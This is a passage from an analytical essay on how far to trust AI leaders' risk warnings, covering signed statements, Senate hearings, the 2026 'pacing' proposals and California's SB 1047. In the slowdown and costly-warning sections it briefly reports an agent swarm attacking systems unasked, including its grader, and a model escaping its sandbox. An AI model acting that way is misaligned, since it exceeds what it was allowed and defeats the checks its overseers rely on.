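Four weeks later, his name was at the top of the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, which people found hard while so many other AI risks were under discussion. A long text also gives potential signers more to object to, as Vardi's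 reaction to the pause letter shows.

The Center also wanted to create common knowledge. Researchers who worried privately would learn how many of their colleagues were worried too, and would know that everyone else had learned it. This can help people who keep quiet because they think they are alone, even if they learn nothing new about AI from the list.

According to CIO Dive, the more than 300 signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Those three leaders' companies could have paused their work, but the leaders could sign this warning about extinction without changing any plans, because the sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism and includes no request for a specific policy.

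Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sincerely agree with the sentence. In the earlier pause example, where the break-even point was 8%, the person at 1% should continue and the person at 50% should pause. Even a government that trusted every signer would therefore not know from their signatures whether to pause.

LeCun rejected the statement. He wrote on Twitter that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it didn't exist yet. He thought it was premature to discuss how to make AI safe until someone had a basic design for one as capable as a dog. The three Turing Award winners were split two to one, which is a poor basis for judging the risk. LeCun's point about timing has since weakened. In July 2026 Meta's chief scientist signed a letter stating that the leading AI companies thought they might be close to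 automating AI research. But the statement still puts a danger that nobody has observed next to pandemics, which have killed millions, and nuclear weapons, which destroyed two cities in 1945.

Researchers who study the present harms of AI, such as bias and misinformation, had already made a different objection to the pause letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts were concerned about how the letter used their work. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said that some people didn't have the privilege of ignoring harms happening now. The philosopher Émile Torres argued in PopSci's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that people who now feared artificial general intelligence had helped create the problem by promoting it as humanity's savior.

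These critics are right that a warning about extinction can make a company leader look responsible with little sacrifice. That is a reason to distrust the leader's motives, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The two camps also overlap more than their argument suggests, since many of the signers Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried mainly about present harms.

### Four later statements

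| Date | Who signed | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Freedom to warn the public about risks without retaliation |
| October 2025 | AI researchers, clergy, royals, politicians and others | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| July 2026 | 1,134 AI company employees at launch | US support for an international effort to build the tools to slow AI development |
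| November 2026 | Scientists, law professors, writers, campaigners and technology executives | Rejection of Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" |

The 2024 list is the shortest, but its signers were in the best position to know their subject, because they had seen for themselves how AI companies treat employees who raise concerns. Some also had a lot to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and refused to promise not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* described all 13 signers as former OpenAI employees, but four of the anonymous signers still worked there and two of the named ones came from Google DeepMind.

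The Future of Life Institute organized the October 2025 statement. Hinton and Bengio signed it, along with Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised the Vatican on AI. Most of these people know little about how to control an AI. But the signatories also demand "strong public buy-in," and Anderson would give a scientist no more authority than a prince on whether the public should have a say. Because both Bannon and Rice signed, politicians can also see that they could support a ban without joining the other side.

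The July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier," had the most relevant expertise behind it. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 five days later. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Such people see new models before the public does, so they should know whether their companies expect to automate AI research soon. They asked for help building tools to slow down AI development but didn't call for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that the tools would be used only if a slowdown ever became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so their employees risked much less by signing than Kokotajlo had.

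The Center for AI Safety led *The MisAnthropic Statement* and published it in November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. According to the statement, the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first," and has weakened its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to win over investors. The statement concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company."

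The early signers included Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner known for his work on causation; the psychologist Steven Pinker; Yudkowsky's coauthor Nate Soares; and about a dozen mathematicians, three of them Fields Medalists. Mathematical skill doesn't help anyone judge a company's safety practices, but some of the charges don't require special expertise. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center accuses Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and anyone can check this by comparing the old policy with the new one. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic is less safe than its rivals, and few of the signers had seen enough of any company's internal work to do so.

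The statement had about 430 signers by the evening of the share sale, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and more than 1,000 five days later. The sale still raised a record of more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter.

### A thousand names, far fewer opinions

Few signers merely repeat each other, as the second expert in Goldman's worst case does, but few are fully independent either. A standard formula from statistics covers the cases in between. Suppose *n* people each estimate a risk, their errors are about equally large, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

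$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation between errors | What 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 independent people |
| 0.01 | about 91 |
| 0.1 | about 10 |

At a correlation of 0.1, a million people would count for no more than ten independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation among people who sign statements about AI, but they read the same papers, go to the same conferences and work for a handful of companies, which suggests it is well above zero. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the July 2026 list on the day it came out. Of the 1,134 signers, 533 worked for Anthropic. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, so it probably attracts people who were already worried.

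The lists also overlap, so adding them together counts some people more than once. Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler signed both the 2024 letter and the July 2026 one. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, which all campaign on AI risk, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) in March, and people from all three signed the statement about Anthropic in November.

If 500 employees have all seen the same worrying test result from an unreleased model, their agreement makes it very unlikely that somebody invented it. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that they have interpreted the result correctly, so a reader would also want the opinion of someone outside the company.

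### The people who didn't sign

A list of signers omits the people who declined, and organizers rarely publish how many people they asked. The Future of Life Institute approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before it released the pause letter, so the early names partly reflect whom it chose to ask.

For the July 2026 letter, at least the size of the workforce is roughly known. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprints a calculation based on LinkedIn headcounts:

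| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |
| All three | 4.2% | 1,095 | 26,300 |

The list would look exactly as it does whether 4.2% of these employees agreed with the letter and all of them signed, or 42% agreed and one in ten of those signed. Readers therefore can't tell from the number of signatures whether agreement was limited to a small, determined minority or shared by close to a majority.

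A missing signature is also hard to interpret. On the first day, 267 people, almost a quarter of the signers, signed anonymously, which suggests that others who agreed may have been too nervous to sign at all. Some employees will have disagreed, and others were busy or never saw the letter. Both the headcounts and the list of signers include many people with no special knowledge of the risk, such as a recruiter and an account executive who signed. As thezvi points out, far more than 4% of the most prominent researchers signed. That is more informative than the overall percentage, though it may partly reflect whom the organizers tried hardest to reach.

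By design, a signed statement warning about AI risk leaves out people who aren't worried. The surveys of AI researchers discussed earlier include their views, though those surveys have their own problems with who responds.

### Signing for opposite reasons

A signature can also be weak evidence of what the signer believes. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain researcher fears extinction, then sees the researcher's name on a broadly worded letter. If 60% of researchers who fear extinction would sign it, and so would 40% of those who don't, the reader's estimate should rise only to about 27%. If the wording were so specific that only 3% of those who don't fear extinction would sign, but 60% of those who do still would, the estimate should rise to about 83%.

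A vaguer letter attracts more names but makes each one less informative. In thezvi's view, the July 2026 letter struck the best available balance between how much it said and who would sign it, and its phrase "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous. Soares was less impressed. He suspected readers would take the phrase to mean the security failures AI companies were already having, while signers could privately take it to mean the end of humanity.

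The signers held very different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Vie McCoy was "not in favor of stopping" and looked forward to a galaxy full of artificial superintelligences. Jacob Coxon, who according to Fortune (2026) resigned from Anthropic that September with a public warning, had also signed. Their agreement is good evidence that someone should build the tools for a slowdown, which is the one thing they all endorsed. A request that appeals to people with such different hopes is probably more robust than one that depends on a single view of the future. But a legislator can't learn from the list whether to use those tools.

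In November, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, presented disagreement as a strength when he said that the people in the coalition against Anthropic "disagree on almost everything." Torres, who had criticized the pause letter in 2023, appeared on the same list as Tegmark, whose institute wrote it. Agreement between opponents is impressive when they have judged the same claim, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

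It isn't clear that these opponents agreed on what they were signing. The statement accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation." The Center's complaint is that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Guillaume Verdon, another signer, founded a movement that wants companies to build AI as fast as possible, and someone with his views would more likely complain that Anthropic asked for too much regulation. Since both can sign the same sentence, a legislator can't tell from their signatures whether the rules Anthropic supported were too weak or too strict.

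## Testimony and proposals by people with a stake, 2023 to 2026

Witnesses before the US Senate have to answer questions about their claims, unlike company leaders who only sign a one-sentence statement about extinction. Witnesses often testify beside people who disagree with them, which gives the public some of the exchange between experts that Goldman valued. But half of the witnesses at two prominent Senate hearings on AI in 2023 worked for companies that Congress was considering regulating.

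### The hearing of May 16, 2023

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened the first hearing by playing a recorded statement that ChatGPT had written, read in a voice that AI software had cloned from his speeches. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), three witnesses then took an oath: Sam Altman of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter that spring.

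Altman testified that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks," but that governments would have to intervene as models became more powerful. He suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a capability threshold. He also supported independent audits and international standards, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI.

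Montgomery called AI "just a tool" and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of it rather than the technology itself. Under her proposal, the riskiest uses would get the strictest rules, companies would assess the effects of those uses, and people would always know when they were dealing with a machine. According to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, her prepared remarks disagreed with proposals by Altman and Marcus.

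Marcus warned about persuasive lies, fraud, bad medical advice and threats to democracy. He wanted a cabinet-level AI agency, an international one, and access for independent scientists before a model's release, as in a clinical trial. He told the senators that the big companies' plan amounted to "trust us," and that OpenAI had begun with a promise to work free of financial pressure but was now largely beholden to Microsoft. He had a stake himself, having founded AI companies. He guessed that AI able to replace a large share of workers might be 50 years away.

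The most revealing exchange began when Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, then asked for his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not about employment and that Altman still hadn't told the senators what it was. Altman replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world," and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong."

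Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which used the word "extinction." His answer under oath had given no sign that he took extinction seriously. That omission counts against the theory that he was using the hearing to advertise a product powerful enough to end the world, since Blumenthal had given him a clear opening to do so. It fits better with the theory that he wanted rules but didn't want to frighten the people who would write them.

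Altman was also more specific about licensing than about liability. He had agreed on a podcast that Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, does not cover AI-generated text. When Senator Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, asked what should follow, Altman said he didn't know the right answer yet and would love to collaborate. Licensing would have put similar burdens on OpenAI and all its largest competitors, while liability would have made OpenAI pay for harm caused by its own products.

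The senators treated Altman with unusual warmth. Durbin couldn't recall another time when large companies had come to "plead with us to regulate them." Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for their help, including in private meetings, and hoped the rest of the industry would follow their example. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run a new AI regulator. Altman said he loved his current job. He also told Kennedy that he owned no equity in OpenAI. That removed the most obvious financial motive, but he still had an interest in the company's success.

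The senators also listened politely to Marcus, and several came to support his idea of a federal AI agency. The law firm Pillsbury lists Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters. But Blumenthal, Josh Hawley and Durbin, who opened the questioning, each put their first question to Altman.

### The hearing of July 25, 2023

Ten weeks later the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who cowrote the standard textbook on AI. It was the Judiciary Committee's fifth AI hearing of the year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). This time the senators did talk about extinction. One observer planned to write down a few quotations on the subject but found enough to fill *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*. The Center for AI Policy, an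 advocacy group, commended the senators and witnesses in *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) for discussing extinction in substance.

Amodei gave the most specific warning. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. He said models at the time could fill in some of the steps hard to find in textbooks, though incompletely and unreliably, and that in two to three years they might fill in all of them. He wanted tighter security for chips and models, mandatory testing of powerful new models, and funding for research on how to test them.

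Only Anthropic could have given the senators that evidence, because it had run the study and kept the details private. Amodei also gave a time window for his prediction. In May 2025, about two months before that window opened, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help with such weapons. The prediction held up fairly well, although the company that made it also ran the tests.

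Bengio told the senators that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He asked for national and international regulation, much more safety research, and defenses against AI that escaped control or served malicious people. Russell, who had worked on AI for over 40 years, described his research question as how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us" (Russell 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He estimated that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and didn't expect companies to hold back on their own with so much money at stake.

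Russell's requests would have burdened the companies far more than Amodei's. He wanted an off switch that would operate if a system copied itself or broke into other computers, and he wanted systems that broke the rules taken off the market, whether they had defamed somebody or helped a terrorist. He thought developers should have to meet these requirements even if they objected that nobody knew how to make language models behave so reliably.

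Amodei, Bengio and Russell agreed that powerful AI was dangerous and that voluntary promises weren't enough. Bengio and Russell had no AI product to protect, so their agreement makes it less likely that Amodei invented the danger for commercial reasons. His interests may have affected what he proposed more than his view of the danger. A company that already tests its models has more reason to support a testing requirement than a rule that could force it to withdraw its only product.

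### The closed forums

In the fall of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums that were closed to reporters, and published the participants' written statements. More than 150 experts took part, according to the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*.

The eighth forum, on December 6, was about "guarding against doomsday scenarios." Its guests included Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded. Just over eight months earlier, reporters at the White House had laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) explains in five pages why people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. In the discussion, Bourgon added that the next general AI systems would differ from earlier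 technology, so the government could not rely on the approach of the past fifty years.

The other guests disagreed about what to worry about. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, stressed the speed of progress, noting that the best model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society told the senators that the best protection against theoretical future risks was to address the ways AI already harmed Americans. In *Written Statement*, Haven (2023) asked for enforceable rules on civil rights, privacy and transparency. Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, said it was misleading to claim that AI developers were playing God. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, also lists Martin Casado, a partner at the venture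 capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose investments gave him a stake in light regulation.

A closed meeting may help people speak frankly, but it hides the part of testimony that helps outsiders most, which is how people respond to questions. Anyone can read the record of May 16 and see that Altman avoided a question until Marcus brought it up. The forums left only the statements each guest had prepared in advance.

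### Who gets to inform Congress

The political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You gathered data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023). They found that different types of witnesses supply different amounts of analytical information, and that partisan considerations affect how much committees rely on outsiders and which outsiders they pick. A witness list therefore partly reflects what a committee's leaders wanted to hear.

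The two 2023 hearings had three company witnesses and three academics, and what the witnesses offered differed greatly. In May, Altman described the six months his company had spent testing GPT-4, and Montgomery described IBM's ethics board and its training courses, which had seven million learners. Only the companies could supply these useful facts, which also made them look good. Marcus gave the senators articles and research about how chatbots change people's opinions. He spoke less from inside knowledge, but his evidence was easier to check.

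People who aren't invited to testify can still submit documents, though a senator is far more likely to remember a witness's five-minute statement. The record of the May hearing includes letters from an engineers' association, a technology trade group, an Alphabet employee and others, and one report of more than 1,200 pages.

Senators also get advice from their own staff, some of whom hold fellowships that outsiders fund. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics said the network drew attention to extinction and away from present harms. That December, *Politico* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through the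 American Association for the Advancement of Science.

The defense of both arrangements is that Congress has too few people who understand AI and little money to hire them. Neither arrangement proves that a fellow took instructions from a donor. But a foundation worried about catastrophe and a company worried about regulation will both tend to support people who find their concerns reasonable. A senator who hears the same opinion from a witness and an aide should therefore ask whether both got it from the same source.

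### What became of the 2023 proposals

In June 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI, the subject on which Altman had been vague. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote that December. The two senators' framework for a broader law, published in September 2023 and based on their hearings, would have created an independent body to license developers of advanced AI, much as Altman and Marcus had suggested. Congress passed neither before its term ended in January 2025.

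The forums led to a 31-page roadmap in May 2024, in which Schumer's group listed "areas of consensus" and left the details to committees. The Future of Life Institute complained in its *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* that the companies were still racing without meaningful guardrails, even though their own leaders had warned of extinction. When Senator Mitt Romney's office invited comments on a framework for extreme AI risks, MIRI (2024) referred his staff to Bourgon's statement. The language was much milder than in Yudkowsky's op-ed, describing "unprecedented levels of prosperity" if humanity handled the transition safely and a significant chance of disaster otherwise.

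By May 2025, both the politics and Altman's position had changed. On May 8, Cruz, now chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked him what would happen if the United States adopted a European-style system in which companies needed government approval in advance. Altman said that would be "disastrous." He still supported some federal rules, as long as they were light.

One could defend the change on the grounds that American companies faced stronger Chinese competition than in 2023, and that a person can favor licenses for a few extremely capable models while opposing a broad European system. But he had himself proposed a licensing requirement two years earlier, and he had since said nothing to suggest that the technology had become less dangerous.

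Neither sincere concern about safety nor a wish to keep competitors out easily explains Altman's reversal. If he had thought in 2023 that licenses were critical for safety, he should have been reluctant to give them up as the models grew stronger, and if he had wanted to keep competitors out, he had more to protect in 2025, when OpenAI was far larger. A simpler explanation may be that his proposal put no burden on OpenAI while Congress was unlikely to act on it, and that he adapted his testimony to what each committee wanted to hear.

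### The slowdown proposals of 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including the one grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like his 2023 warning, this one has a date, so people can check it by September 2027.

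His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did, but the steps that would slow development depended on other companies and governments.

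Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the leaders of the other main AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman admitted that the shift toward safety would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). At the end of the month the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

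In a second essay on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

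Altman and his cofounder Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI," but want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty.

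It does suggest a yardstick, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* words

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10. If the probability were one fifth, the perplexity would be 5, so lower is better. A limit would stop companies from going below a certain perplexity until they had better safeguards.

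Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and praised OpenAI for sharing its data, but objected that the measure covers only the first stage of training. Models learn to solve scientific problems and write code largely in a later stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. Kaplan thought a limit on perplexity would push companies to put more effort into that stage and would be easy to game.

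Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest competitor, but readers can test his objection without guessing his motives. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that models anyone can download still improved at a fixed perplexity, about 52% as fast as the best of them improved overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is, especially if companies responded to the limit by working harder on other ways to improve their models.

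### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, criticized Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. He argued that risk assessments and audits are fixed costs, which "big labs can absorb" and small companies can't (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

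The arithmetic behind the charge is sound. If a rule costs every company $100 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue loses 0.5% of it, while a startup with $200 million loses half. The large company gains if the customers it wins from failed startups are worth more than $100 million. But if the rule applies only to companies that spend billions on training, the startup pays nothing and the rule doesn't protect the large company. So the charge depends on whom a law covers, and Amodei had published only an outline. Exempting small models also carries a risk, because people can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

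Others used the same suspicion to reach the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is a fool to reject regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, then notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He sees this as a reason to give someone else control of the pace. Legislators who suspect capture have reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but they still have to decide on other grounds whether rules are needed.

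In September, Sacks also asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). The companies answer that a cautious company that slows down alone will fall behind a reckless one. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so without an enforceable agreement to slow down, both race and get 1 instead of 3.

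Private companies that make such an agreement may break antitrust law. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that they called the leaders' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. The lawsuit makes the request for government help look more reasonable. But customers could lose from a slowdown even if every company meant well, because competitors who agree to hold back a product usually face less pressure to cut prices.

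The testimony and proposals had not produced a federal law by early December. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, had called consensus on such a law "almost unimaginable this year." The gratitude shown to AI leaders in 2023 was also gone. By October, Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found lawmakers and White House officials tired of these leaders and inclined to see them as a political liability. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for Amodei's November plan. Voters also had little trust in the company leaders.

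### When a warning costs something

People often say that a warning about one's own product is credible because it hurts sales. Others say it is worthless because it brings publicity or protection from competitors. A simple model shows when each is right. Let *B* be what a leader gains privately from a warning, *C* what it costs, and *S* the value the leader puts on reducing the danger. A leader who believes in the danger will warn when *B* + *S* is greater than *C*. One who doesn't believe in it has an *S* of zero, and will warn only when *B* is greater than *C*. The warning separates them only if

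$$B < C < B + S$$

Suppose *B* is 5 and a sincere leader's *S* is 10. If the warning costs 3, both the sincere and the insincere leader give it, so the public learns nothing about their beliefs. If it costs 8, only the sincere leader gives it. If it costs 20, neither does, so silence isn't much evidence of safety when a warning is expensive to give.

What matters, then, is how the cost compares with the benefit, and this differs a good deal among the things AI leaders have done:

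| Action | Cost to the company | Possible private benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Altman suggests licenses, May 2023 | None unless Congress acted | Goodwill, fewer new competitors |
| OpenAI pauses training of its strongest models, August and September 2026 | Lost time | Reassurance after models escaped containment |
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators, fall 2026 | Some secrecy, and the risk of bad reports | A reputation for safety before its share sale |
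| OpenAI and Anthropic publish their training figures, November and December 2026 | Competitors learn where they stand | Influence over a shared yardstick |
| Anthropic delays training its next model by six weeks, fall 2026 | Lost time | Reassurance for regulators and customers |

The companies sacrificed more through their actions in 2026 than through their statements in 2023. OpenAI claims that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost." Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the company's perplexity scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thanked OpenAI for accepting that disadvantage. The pauses also partly answer Sacks, since they show that the companies can slow down for a few weeks without anyone's permission.

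These costs are still hard to compare with the benefits. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI stopped some training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for testing. A company in that position might pause to protect its reputation even if its leaders weren't worried about extinction. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points," but without figures for both, readers can't tell whether it lost more than it gained in trust. Months of warnings didn't scare investors away from Anthropic's record share sale in November, but that doesn't mean the warnings attracted them.

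Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, economists could get better evidence by tracking the share price on days when a strict AI bill unexpectedly gains or loses support. If investors expect the bill to protect Anthropic from competitors, its shares should rise when the bill gains support, while companies that invest in AI startups should lose value. If investors expect the bill mainly to slow Anthropic down, its shares should fall. One such day would prove little, because news that changes support for a bill, such as an accident, can also affect the share price directly.

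Lobbying records could show whether a company asks legislators in private for the rules its leader requests in public. The text of the amendments it supports would be even more useful, because a leader who wants protection for the company has no reason to support exemptions for small competitors or liability for harm done by its own models. Dropping a demand because a new committee chairman dislikes it would count against a leader's stated fear of catastrophe.

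Even when a warning costs the speaker a lot of money, it shows only that the speaker believes it. People have given up fortunes for false ideas, and a sincere executive may work among colleagues who share the mistake. VandeHei and Allen mention reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. That makes it less likely that the warnings are a marketing ploy by a few executives, though the employees may all be reacting to the same few tests.

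The embedded evaluators could help most with this problem, because they can examine the models instead of the leaders' motives. Amodei wants them to report incidents and assess both the finished models and how a company trains them. Their reports will be more useful to the public if the company can't edit them, choose which ones to publish or replace evaluators whose findings it dislikes.

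## Op-eds and expert letters in the fight over California's AI safety bill

In August 2024, while Congress was still discussing AI, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which was meant to prevent AI catastrophes. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced it that February. The Assembly approved it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In the weeks before the veto, some of the world's best-known AI researchers wrote op-eds and letters for and against it. They disagreed partly about what the bill required, which readers could check without knowing anything about AI.

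### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered new versions of those models if a company spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning (further training).

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write and follow a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm," and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

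The bill would also have required developers to get an outside audit every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, those limits would be $20 million and $60 million, on top of any damages. The bill also included protections for employees who reported dangers and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

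The bill would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. A training run at exactly both limits would cost one dollar per 10¹⁸ calculations. At half that price, the same run would cost $50 million, too little for the bill to apply. A state agency could have changed the computing limit from 2027, but the cost limit would have risen only with inflation. The cost limit protected small developers, but it also meant the rules would not apply to a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

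### Eminent researchers on both sides

On August 6, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li attacked the bill in a Fortune op-ed, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). She argued that it would punish developers for misuse they couldn't predict, cripple academic research and "shackle open-source development," in which developers let anyone download, run and modify their models. She added that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, and offered to help Wiener write a better one.

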